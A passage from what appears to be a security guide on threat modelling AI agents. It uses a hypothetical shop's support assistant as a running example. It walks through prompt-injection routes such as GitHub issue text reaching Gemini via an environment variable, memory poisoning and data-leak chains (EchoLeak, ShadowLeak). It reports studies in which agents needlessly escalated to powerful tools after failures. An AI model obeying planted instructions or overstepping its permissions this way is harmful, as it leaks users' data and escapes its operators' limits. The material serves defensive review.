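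Arranging threats into trees shows how an attacker could combine them, which a list of separate threats doesn't. Nagaraja and Bahsi built such trees from a STRIDE analysis. Each path runs from a precondition, such as control of a user's account, through an attack to a harmful result. In their healthcare example, many threats converged on a few paths with shared weak points, which can help a team decide what to fix first.

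Prompt injection does not clearly belong to any one of the six categories. A planted instruction tampers with the prompt, but it may then disclose data or give an attacker new privileges. Zhang and colleagues divide tampering into untrusted text that enters a prompt or memory and untrusted data that steers tools and skills. They argue that the code patterns differ so much that an auditor's search rules for one would not catch the other.

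They also dropped the denial-of-service category, because most such problems can't be detected by examining source code, and the repudiation category, which they considered a separate matter of audit logging. Both decisions suit their scanner, but the shop should keep repudiation because it needs audit logs to explain a strange refund.

### How STRIDE GPT and ASTRIDE build their prompts

*STRIDE GPT* uses a language model to write a STRIDE threat model. The user describes the application, including its type, how people log in, whether it faces the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. The tool can use this description to draft a data flow diagram, which the user then corrects. Once the user approves the diagram, the tool inserts it into later prompts as the authoritative model of the system.

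It makes sense to correct the diagram before the model starts on the threats, since one missing arrow could affect many of them. But the model then relies on the diagram, so any remaining omission can leave a gap in the threats it lists. If the shop forgot the arrow from memory back to the assistant, the model would be unlikely to suggest a threat there.

For agents, the user selects "Agentic AI application". The prompts then include the OWASP Agentic Top 10, ten risk categories coded ASI01 to ASI10, and assign each to one of the six STRIDE categories. The model also checks the description for common designs and applies threats specific to each, such as memory poisoning for persistent memory and rogue tool providers for a set of outside tools. It also looks for attacks that spread across components, such as a poisoned document that changes an agent's goal, leads to misuse of a tool and ends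 with stolen data.

The tool can also explore a codebase by itself, and its release notes describe how earlier versions could miss inputs. The planning model received an alphabetical sample of file names, so one large directory could fill the sample. On one application, the plan left out two of six services, but the tool still reported a complete run. Version 0.20 samples from every directory, checks each quoted piece of code against the actual file, and records whether the analysis of each part finished, failed or ran out of budget. These changes make an incomplete review easier to notice, but a reported threat can still be wrong even when the code it quotes exists.

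*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) found that small changes to the wording, spacing or line breaks of STRIDE prompts affected how models classified threats and whether their output was valid. It suggests giving the model an expert role, defining the task and restricting answers to the STRIDE categories, since models may otherwise invent labels. This restriction makes the output tidier, but a model that finds a prompt injection then has to put it in a category that fits poorly.

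*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, "A", for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and reasoning subversion, in which an attacker disrupts how the agent reasons about its task. Three models that can read images each propose threats from a picture of the architecture, and a fourth model combines their proposals using a single prompt. The fourth model is instructed to give each threat's category, affected component, description and remedy. It is not instructed to identify who wrote an input or trace the path from that writer to the harm, so an engineer would have to work these out separately.

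The new category explicitly covers prompt injection, but it groups it with unsafe tool use, which occurs at a different boundary and needs different fixes. There is little evidence that ASTRIDE finds more threats. Bandara and colleagues trained their models on about 1,200 synthetic records and mostly present example answers from before and after training. In one example, a model found only prompt injection in a diagram before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool invocation afterward. The training curves suggested that the model had partly overfitted, so it could do worse on unfamiliar systems.

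### Nine patterns in automated GitHub jobs

Trail of Bits starts from code instead of a diagram. Its auditor for GitHub workflows, the skill compared with Anthropic's command above, checks for nine patterns. A GitHub issue is a bug report or request, and anyone with an account can usually open one on a public project.

| Group | Pattern | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Routes for untrusted input | Environment variable | Text from an issue or similar event in a variable that the prompt names |
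| | Direct insertion | The same text placed in the prompt itself |
| | Fetch by command | A prompt that tells the agent to download an issue or proposed change |
| | Outside code | A job with the project's own privileges that downloads a stranger's proposed change |
| | Error logs | Build output or logs passed to the prompt |
| Unsafe use of output | Command within a command | A permitted command that can run a second one inside it |
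| | Running the answer | A later step that executes the agent's answer as code |
| Settings that make either worse | Weak sandbox | Full access to the machine, or no limit on commands |
| | Open access | A setting that lets any user start the agent |

The reviewer has to record who can write the text that reaches the model. For example, a stranger who proposes a change to a project may be able to choose the wording of an error message in the build log, even though the log appears to come entirely from the project's own software.

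Trail of Bits treats the first seven patterns as ways to carry out an injection and the two settings only as things that make an injection worse, so a dangerous setting on its own gets a low rating. This avoids alarms about settings that no attacker can reach, but it may understate the risk of open access. Daelman reports in *PromptPwnd* that the security company Aikido tested Anthropic's agent for GitHub. By default, only users who can edit the project can start the agent. When Aikido switched off this restriction, an attacker who could start the agent could almost always obtain a privileged access token. This was true even if the prompt contained no outside text, because the agent could use its tools to find the attacker's text. The auditor's quick check for fetched text looks for download commands in the prompt, so it could miss an agent that fetches the text without being told to.

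### From a public issue to the model

Trail of Bits illustrates the environment-variable route, the one that reviewers tend to miss, with a workflow in which Google's Gemini agent sorts new issues. Traced from the attacker's first action to the harm, the flow looks like this:

1. A stranger opens an issue and writes instructions for the agent in its body.
2. GitHub starts the workflow and copies the body into a variable called `ISSUE_BODY`.
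3. The workflow gives the agent a prompt to review the text in `ISSUE_BODY`.
4. The agent reads the variable, and the stranger's text enters the model's context. This happens at runtime.
5. The model follows the instructions and uses a tool to publish a secret. This also happens at runtime, and only a test can show whether the model would do it.

A search for direct insertion checks the prompt for an expression such as `github.event.issue.body`, which GitHub replaces with the stranger's text. In this workflow, the expression is a few lines above the prompt, where the file defines its variables. The prompt contains only the variable's name, so the search finds nothing.

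Copying untrusted text into an environment variable doesn't protect a language model, which reads the words the same way however they arrive. An experienced reviewer may think it does, because GitHub's *Code injection* recommends this step before using the text in a command script. The step works for scripts because the program that runs the commands can then treat the text as a value instead of as part of the code.

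To catch this route, a reviewer can search the entire workflow for fields that strangers control, note which variables receive them, and then look for those variables in prompts. For the first step, GitHub's *Script injections* warns about fields whose names end in words such as `title`, `body`, `message`, `label` or `email`, and points out that even a branch name can contain a command.

Google's repository for the Gemini agent had this flaw. According to Daelman, the workflow copied the title and body of each issue into variables that the prompt named. The agent had a command for editing issues and access to several secrets, including a token that could edit issues. In a private copy of the project with test credentials, Aikido opened an issue with hidden instructions, and the model wrote the secrets into the issue's text. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

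Direct insertion still occurs. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a workflow in the repository of Cline, an AI coding tool, that anyone with a GitHub account could have used to compromise Cline's official releases between December 21, 2025 and February 9, 2026. Willison (2026) notes that the prompt included the issue title, so a simple search could have found this flaw. Such a search is worth running because it is quick, but a clean result rules out only one of the five input routes.

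Trail of Bits rates direct insertion as more severe than routes with several steps. That ranking is reasonable when the extra steps might fail, as when the agent has to choose to fetch an issue. It is harder to justify for an environment variable in the prompt, because the model is meant to read the untrusted text either way.

### The support assistant's boundary table

A search for direct insertion would probably also miss the shop's most important input, the emails. The scanner in *Agent Audit* looks for code that joins user input to a system prompt, but the support assistant receives emails as results from `read_email`, so there may be no such code. The four-step procedure gives the following table instead.

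| Flow | Who can influence the text | Boundary | What acts on it next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model to the application | The provider and its data suppliers | Model | Everything the assistant does |
| System prompt to the model | The shop's engineers | Context, trusted side | The model |
| Emails and attachments to the model | Anyone who writes in | Context | The model |
| Customer records to the model | Customers and staff | Context | The model |
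| Help articles to the model | Staff who edit them | Context | The model |
| Memory to the model | Anyone whose earlier email shaped a summary | Context | The model |
| Replies from the payment and ticket services to the model | Those services, and customers whose words they repeat | Context | The model |
| Model to `look_up_customer` | Anyone whose text is in the context | Execution | The customer database |
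| Model to `issue_refund` | Same | Execution | The payment service |
| Model to `send_reply` | Same | Execution | The mail server, then whoever receives the email |
| Model to `open_ticket` | Same | Execution | Support staff |
| Model to memory | Same | Execution | Later conversations |

The next part of the review compares what each of these tools can do with what its task requires. The table already shows some flows that a list of emails would not, including one that ends with an employee. If a planted instruction makes the assistant open a ticket saying that a manager has approved a refund, an employee may issue the refund, since they might trust a message from the shop's own system more than an email from a stranger.

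Memory appears twice, once as an output and once as an input, which allows an attack to wait:

1. A stranger writes to the shop in Ms Khan's name and says that she now wants her order details sent to a different address.
2. The assistant stores this in its summary of the conversation. A live test must confirm this step.
3. Weeks later, Ms Khan asks about a parcel, and the application adds the summary to the prompt.
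4. The assistant sends her order history to the stranger's address. This also needs a live test.

The only email in the second conversation is a harmless one from Ms Khan. A reviewer who treated memory as the shop's own notes would repeat the mistake of trusting `ISSUE_BODY` because a developer had named it. One remedy is to store the sender's verified identity with each summary and keep text from unverified senders out of memory.

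### What three methods found in one company's system

In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried existing threat-modeling methods on a real system that resembles the support assistant. The system is a small company's software that reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports, partly using language models. Its diagram has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside entities.

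The researchers searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 results to eight suitable studies, and chose three methods. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for groups of assets, such as data and models. ADMIn organises the analysis around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds items such as prompts and trained models to the diagram and is the only one of the three with its own software. The researchers applied all three to the four processes that involve generative AI, then compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, which predates its list for agents.

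Nine of the ten OWASP categories applied to the system. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each found threats in four: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, poisoned data or models, and excessive use of computing resources. The AI-as-a-Service framework found threats in all of these except prompt injection. None of the methods found threats in the other five: the supply chain, unsafe handling of the model's output, excessive agency (giving a model more power or independence than is safe), leaks of the system prompt, and misinformation.

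The methods were therefore better at tracing text into the model than at tracing the model's output to whatever acts on it. For the shop, they might have flagged the hostile email but not the refund. A team that uses one of these methods should also do the fourth step of the procedure by hand.

Seven members of the company's development team then read a summary of the results and rated each method. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven measures, including the effort needed for regular use. One developer said the team would not have noticed on its own the risk of data leaking through cloud services. The developers wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to their ticket system. None of them had applied the methods, so their ratings are first impressions. The study covers one system, and the researchers had to judge which OWASP category each threat belonged to.

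### Agents that play several roles

The security company Bishop Fox makes a more basic objection to these diagrams in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026). It argues that STRIDE suits components with clear, stable roles, whereas an AI agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The agent may be a trusted insider to one part of a system and a possible attacker to another. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool feature overview* shows that users build each diagram from separate symbols for processes, data stores and outside parties, which encourages them to see each component as having a single role.

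The practitioner study gives this objection some support. All three methods used diagrams of this general kind, and all three missed excessive agency, the risk one would expect reviewers to miss when they draw an agent as an ordinary process. But two of the methods found prompt injection in every process they examined, so such diagrams can still be used to find some risks specific to language models. The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection because its list of threats didn't include it, and the other gaps may have a similar cause. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did not try a method without fixed roles, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

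A reviewer can also answer the objection by labelling the component separately for each flow. In Stellar's *STRIDE template*, a form for software projects, the reviewer applies the STRIDE questions to each interaction in the diagram. The support assistant is a process handling untrusted input when it reads an email, and a data store that might leak while Ms Khan's address is in its context. When it requests a refund, it is an actor, and the payment service should check its authority as it would any other actor's. The three questions from Zhang and colleagues fit this approach because they concern what crosses a boundary and don't assume that a component has a permanent role.

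Bishop Fox considers STRIDE sufficient for an agent that only passes requests between an employee and an internal database. For an agent that uses outside services and acts more independently, it recommends adding MAESTRO, a framework that examines seven layers of an AI system, from the underlying model to the other agents and services around it.

Labelling each flow separately takes more work. With 27 flows and six STRIDE categories, the small company would have 162 questions to answer. A language model can draft the answers quickly, but someone still has to check them. The reviewer can save time by starting with flows that cross a boundary, as long as memory and other stores of old text are outside the boundary around the model.

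Relabelling also can't add missing flows to the diagram. Designers tend to draw the steps they expect, such as a complaint that leads to a refund, but an agent chooses its next tool as it runs. The reviewer should therefore draw an arrow from the model to every tool it can call after reading a given input. The shop's diagram would then show that even an email asking only about opening hours could lead to a call to `issue_refund`.

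## Comparing what an agent can do with what it needs to do

A stranger's email could set off any of the support assistant's tools, as the boundary table shows. The harm this might do depends on what the tools can reach. A reviewer can find out by asking five questions in order:

1. Which tools exist? The list should come from the running system, because the documentation may omit a tool that an engineer added for a test. Even an accurate list goes out of date if a provider changes a tool after the review.
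2. Whose credentials do they use? An agent may act with the authority of the user who gave it the task, or with an identity of its own. Tools can also share a credential. The shop's `read_email` and `send_reply` use the same mailbox token, so the token behind a tool that only reads mail can also send it.
3. What do those credentials allow? The answer is usually in the settings of the service that accepts the credential. The assistant's memory and `look_up_customer` share a database account, which must have some power to write, or the assistant couldn't save its summaries. The reviewer should check whether the account can also alter customer records.
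4. Which actions need approval? The reviewer should note who gives it, and what would stop the agent from going ahead without it.
5. What do the tools allow in combination? Looking up a record and sending an email are both routine in customer support, but together they can leak a customer's data.

### Declared, effective and needed permissions

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as one operation on one resource, such as reading Ms Khan's record. An agent's effective authority is then the set of all permissions it can cause the system to use, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

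A review compares three sets of permissions. The declared set, D, is what the agent may do according to its tool descriptions, documentation and system prompt. The effective set, E, is what it can actually do. The needed set, N, is what its task requires. The excess, E minus N, is every permission the agent has but does not need.

Suppose the shop has 40,000 customers and one of them, Ms Khan, asks for a refund on a late parcel. The assistant's system prompt includes an instruction never to refund more than £50, but the payment key has no limit.

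| Tool | Declared | Effective | Needed for this email | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read_email` | Read incoming mail | Read the whole support inbox | Read Ms Khan's messages | Everyone else's messages |
| `look_up_customer` | Find a customer's record | Read 40,000 records | Read Ms Khan's record | 39,999 records |
| `issue_refund` | Refund up to £50 | Refund any sum on any order | Refund up to £50 on the late order | Larger refunds, and refunds on other orders |
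| `send_reply` | Reply to the customer | Email any address | Email Ms Khan's verified address | Every other address |
| `open_ticket` | Create a ticket | Create any number of tickets | Create one ticket | All further tickets |

The refund limit doesn't restrict what the assistant can do, because it works only as long as the model obeys it. A planted instruction might override it, or the model might misread an amount. A reviewer who compared what the assistant needs to do with what it is told it may do would find no problem with the size of refunds. Comparing what it needs to do with what it can do shows that it could refund £5,000.

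The shop can enforce the limit by having the payment service, or the code of `issue_refund`, reject larger sums. It also needs a limit on the daily total, because a cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds.

The comparison can also reveal missing permissions, those in N but not in E. If the assistant may open only records that match the sender's address, it can't help a customer who writes from a new one. When customers complain, engineers may restore access to every record, so these cases are worth planning for before tightening permissions.

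### The Instagram takeovers

In 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant that Meta had built for people locked out of their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which the attacker could use to reset the password. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the start of the breach to April 17, about six weeks before Meta discovered it.

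Willison (2026) thought this hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for letting a support bot complete the whole account-recovery process. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the tool "functioned as intended". It attributes the takeovers to a bug in separate code that failed to check whether the email address belonged to the account.

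These explanations are compatible. For its usual task, the assistant needs permission to send a reset link only to the address already on the account. Without the check, it could make the system send a link for any account to any address. A reviewer who read only a description of the tool might have found nothing wrong, because the extra access came from code elsewhere. Requesting a reset link for a test account, to an address that account had never used, would have exposed the flaw.

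Meta disabled the tool and said it would fix the check before relaunching it. That limits what the assistant can do, regardless of what anyone tells it. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, already had a similar effect. The attackers said their method failed on accounts that used it.

What the agent needs to do is harder to define for people who have lost access to their old email address. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security lists relinking a lost address among the assistant's intended jobs. A rule that allows only the address on file would prevent the assistant from helping these users. They need some other proof of identity, and software outside the model should check it.

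### Broad tools and shared powers

A list of allowed tools would not have revealed Meta's problem, because one tool can cover a wide range of actions. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) traces this partly to OAuth, a common standard for giving one program access to another. OAuth typically grants a type of operation, such as making transfers, when the user's task calls for only a specific one, such as sending $100 to Bob. The paper proposes tying authorisation to the task instead.

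In a GitHub example from Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a coding assistant with a common type of access token can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would remove the excess, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The access an agent needs changes from task to task, while most credentials stay the same.

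An attacker who hijacks an agent can potentially use all its tools' permissions, including those the current task doesn't use. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that carefully written injections made agents misuse their privileges in about 85% of cases on average. The agents had 122 tools from ten real MCP servers and no added defences, so the figure shows how little protection the four models provided by themselves.

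A combined list of an agent's permissions still understates the danger, because it doesn't show what an attacker could do by using them in sequence. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) describes a support agent that reads a customer's ticket asking it to collect logs from the company's data stores and upload them to an outside address. The attacker can write only to the ticket system, but the agent can both read the logs and upload them.

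Checking each call separately may not prevent this. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) cites a system called ChainCaps as evidence that every call in a chain can pass its own check while the chain is unsafe. At the shop, a useful check on `send_reply` would have to detect whether the email contains data from a customer's record.

The "lethal trifecta" is researchers' name for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A related rule forbids an agent from having all three in one session, and treats the ability to change things as equivalent to external communication. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa use this rule to set a price for extra authority. They multiply the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the three properties that the session already has. The multiplier is 1.5 with one property and 3 with two, and the system refuses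 any request that would add the third. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the permission, because the data the agent has read remains in its context. The scheme is a proposal, and its effectiveness is an open question.

Taken literally, the rule would forbid the support assistant, which has to read strangers' emails, consult private records and reply. The shop can instead narrow each permission until the combination can do little harm. If the assistant can open only the verified sender's record and write only to that sender's address, a stranger's planted instruction can't get Ms Khan's order history. Each of the original permissions may have been needed in some form, so a reviewer who finds no unnecessary permissions should still examine what they allow together.

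### Measuring effective permissions

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a scanner that automates some of this work for MCP servers. Its static mode searches Python code and tool descriptions for words and patterns that suggest a capability, such as running commands or writing files. Its sandboxed mode runs the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile test inputs and records the commands it runs, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. The scanner combines the capabilities it finds into a risk score out of 100 and recommends restrictions, such as making folders read-only.

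Huang and colleagues tried both modes on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static mode flagged both of the Python servers but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't analyze. Sandboxed mode flagged all nine. However, five of the JavaScript servers received the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from indirect prompt injection to outdated packages. The scanner may have detected behavior that these servers shared rather than their individual flaws. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

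The second test used MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in tool descriptions. The scanner flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%), but rated 92.3% as low risk and none higher than medium. Huang and colleagues suggest that a company could block any code change that the scanner rates as critical, but that rule would have let all of these samples through.

The scanner measures only part of E. It might show that the server behind `look_up_customer` connects to a database, but not that the database account can read all 40,000 records, which depends on settings elsewhere. It also doesn't measure N. A file-writing tool gets the same warning whether or not the agent's job requires writing files, so someone still has to work out which capabilities are excessive.

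### Working out what a task needs

One way to estimate what an agent needs (N) is to run experiments. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the instruction files that coding agents read when they open a project, since an attacker could use these files to request excessive permissions. A language model converts the requests into a formal list. The system then removes one permission at a time and reruns the task in a restricted sandbox. If the results still pass the functional tests, the task didn't need that permission.

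The shop could do the same with a test copy of the assistant and a set of sample emails. The results depend on the samples, though. If none of them involves a parcel sent to the wrong country, a permission needed only for such cases will look unnecessary.

A task may also have more than one minimal set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) analysed the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. In Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had several minimal sets, and these always authorised different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%.

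For example, the support assistant might be able to locate Ms Khan's parcel from her order record, which also exposes her purchases, or from the courier's messages in the support inbox, which also exposes other people's mail. If an engineer removed only one permission at a time, each would seem unnecessary, because the assistant could still use the other. The reviewer has to decide which one to keep, based on which would do less harm if an attacker could use it.

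A language model can also estimate N, and the shop's review prompt has it do so by comparing each credential with the task. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic tasks for coding agents. For each task, a model sees the instruction and the computer environment, and writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs check whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

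Leading models often omitted permissions the task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones in the same policy, so telling a model to be stricter would not be enough. More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It made each model more consistent in its own type of error, with some writing policies that were too broad and others writing ones that were too tight.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job in two. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry for a justification and for sensitive data. This improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested. The benchmark covers files on a computer, not customer records or refunds, but the shop could easily split its own instruction the same way. The model would first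 list every permission needed to handle a sample of real emails, then try to justify each one.

### Which tools agents choose

Even a correct list of permissions doesn't show how an agent will use them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated scenarios in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. In one, the agent has to change an employee's manager in a company's records. Three of its tools make the change through the normal personnel system, with its checks and notifications. The other three use far greater powers, such as writing directly to the database. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent doesn't need the more powerful ones.

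The first attempt with a lower-privilege tool returns a temporary error, such as a maintenance outage. The agent has up to five turns and can try again, switch to another lower-privilege tool or escalate. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the adequate lower-privilege ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The problem got worse when tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it escalated in 13 after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

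Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. In one model, it cut the score for harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is probably because a request such as changing an employee's manager is legitimate, so there is nothing to refuse. Training models specifically to choose weaker tools worked better, reducing the rate of over-privileged choices for Qwen3-8B to 27%.

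A follow-up study, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether agents would choose better if they could see how powerful each tool was. It ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models, with a label added to each tool description, such as "write, cost 3/10" for a normal personnel tool and "administer, cost 8/10" for a direct change to the database.

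Labels about privilege reduced premature use of powerful tools. The largest drop was in Qwen3.5-397B, from 38.4% to 19.1%. Labels about response time had no such benefit, so the improvement came from the information about privilege. But the privilege labels mostly delayed escalation. In the same model, cases in which the agent escalated after trying all three weaker tools once rose by 15.1 percentage points. These escalations were also unnecessary, because every weaker tool would have worked on a second attempt.

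The labels worked best when combined with an instruction to use the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. However, five of the eight models did so in fewer than a third of scenarios, even with the best setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated but often stopped after three errors and reported the failure. This counted as an incomplete task in the study, though for a shop it may be better than escalating.

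The two studies used simulated tools, and their results for the same model can differ widely, so the exact rates are a poor guide to any particular product. For example, Llama-3.1-8B made over-privileged choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the follow-up. The effect of failures is better established. In the follow-up, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of scenarios without errors, compared with 56.6% where its use counted as premature with them.

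A review of granted permissions can't predict which ones an agent will use. Suppose an engineer gives the support assistant a tool that exports the whole customer database for a monthly report. The logs might show that the assistant never uses it when answering emails. Then `look_up_customer` goes down for ten minutes, and the assistant exports all 40,000 records to find Ms Khan's. The logs didn't reveal this risk because they covered only days when `look_up_customer` worked. Removing the export tool from the assistant is safer than relying on a label or on past behavior. A runtime test should include tool failures as well as hostile emails.

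### Approval screens and enforcement

Companies often keep a powerful tool available but require someone to approve its use. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the commercial agents tended to offer either frequent approval requests or an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control.

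Frequent approval requests give people control in principle, but people may stop reading them if they see too many. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an approval step will catch a bad action, particularly if some skills include instructions not to ask at all. The users weren't necessarily careless, since many of the requests may have been harmless.

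The label on a setting can also be misleading. In the Claude chatbot, Michael and Roesner set a tool to "Needs approval", but the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. Its internal record marked the action as not requiring approval. The only other options were to always allow the tool or block it. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for automatic review. It was off by default, but once a user turned it on, it applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT asked for approval before every action covered by a permission, except in agent mode, where it used a remote browser and opened Gmail without any such control.

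Withdrawing a permission could be difficult too. When a user reopened an old session in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, the session still had access to its folders. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access within the app. They could not inspect the agents' code, and the products may have changed since, so a reviewer should repeat these checks on the version in use.

Of the 21 systems proposed in research, twelve used deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary software or the user, rather than a second model, decides whether an action may proceed. Eleven defined their policies formally. But none combined these features while requiring little effort from the user, and none had a mathematical proof that its enforcement code worked correctly. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

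An approval may also do more than permit one action. *When Answering Is Administering* points out that, in coding agents, anyone who can answer a permission request implicitly gains the right to change the agent's standing policy. If an employee at the shop selects "always allow" for one refund, the assistant has broader effective permissions when handling every later email. The reviewer should check how long an approval lasts and what it covers.

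*SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect access rules in a fictional consulting firm, supports enforcing refusals in software wherever a program can check the rule. A program can check "No refund above £50", but somebody has to judge whether a complaint about a damaged vase is genuine.

For larger refunds, the shop could have the payment service require an employee's one-time approval for a specific order and amount. The employee should see Ms Khan's original email and order record, not just the assistant's summary, because a planted instruction could have shaped the summary. If the assistant requests a different amount or tries to use the approval twice, the payment service should refuse.

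## Tracing private data to the places it can leak

An agent can have only the permissions it needs and still expose private data. The support assistant has to read Ms Khan's record and open a ticket about her late parcel, but those same permissions let it copy her home address into the ticket. The reviewer therefore has to trace where the data can go as well as check the permissions.

Source-to-sink tracing applies the taint analysis described earlier to private data. Here, a source is a place that holds private data, and a sink is a place where another person or system can read it. Sources in an AI system include customer records, retrieved files, memory, and secrets such as passwords and keys. Replies and tickets are obvious sinks. Reviewers more often forget the logs, the outside services that tools call, and the provider that runs the model. Links and images are sinks too, because a web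 address can contain data, which the server receives when someone clicks the link or a program loads the image.

For each source, the reviewer works out which sinks its data can reach, who can read it there, and whether the task requires that access. Searching for exact values can miss leaks, because a model can turn "14 Mill Lane" into "the customer's house near the mill". As with untrusted text, it is safer to assume that private data in the model's context can reach any later tool call.

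### Theft and over-sharing

Private data can leak because an attacker steals it or because the system shares too much during normal operation. Microsoft (2025) lists theft of a user's data among the possible effects of indirect prompt injection, along with unintended actions that use the user's credentials.

An agent can over-share private data even when there is no attacker. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The tool that reads the file returns the whole transaction record, and the agent forwards the card number and security code too.

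Theft and over-sharing need different evidence and different fixes. To show that theft is possible, a reviewer needs to find a path from the attacker's text to a sink the attacker can read. An ordinary request is enough to show over-sharing. A filter for planted instructions would not have protected the card number, and shorter tickets would not stop a stranger who can make the assistant write to any address.

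### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Aim Security, a security company, discovered it in January 2025, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). An outsider could exploit it just by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the leak to a combination of four features, each with an ordinary use.

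| Feature | Ordinary use | Role in the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Outsiders write to employees | Brought the attacker's text to Copilot |
| Access to company content | Copilot answers questions about the company's work | Supplied the private data |
| Following instructions in text | Copilot carries out requests | Let the attacker's text direct what Copilot retrieved |
| Outbound requests | Answers can involve content from elsewhere | Carried the data to a place the attacker could observe |

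The second feature covered a lot of data. United Nations University's *The silent threat lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists emails, Teams conversations, and files in OneDrive and SharePoint. A reviewer who examined each feature separately might have approved all four. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have had to trace a company document through Copilot to the outgoing request and ask who could have started the process.

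Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The public record is little help to anyone looking for a similar path. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies the flaw as command injection and omits how the data got out.

Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, but the repair took about five months. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss blames the flaw on mixing trusted and untrusted data, and expects similar flaws in other companies' agents.

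At least two later cases followed similar paths. In ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained the data it found. The request came from the service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring tools might have shown nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described SearchLeak, which could expose emails, files and one-time login codes. The user had to click a link, but the link was on a Microsoft domain, which made it harder for phishing filters to detect.

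### The lethal trifecta

Five days after the EchoLeak news, Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) described the combination mentioned earlier: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

Willison's definition of external communication includes loading an image or offering the user a link to click. A single tool can provide all three capabilities. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues that anyone could write, access private repositories, and publish what it found by opening a pull request.

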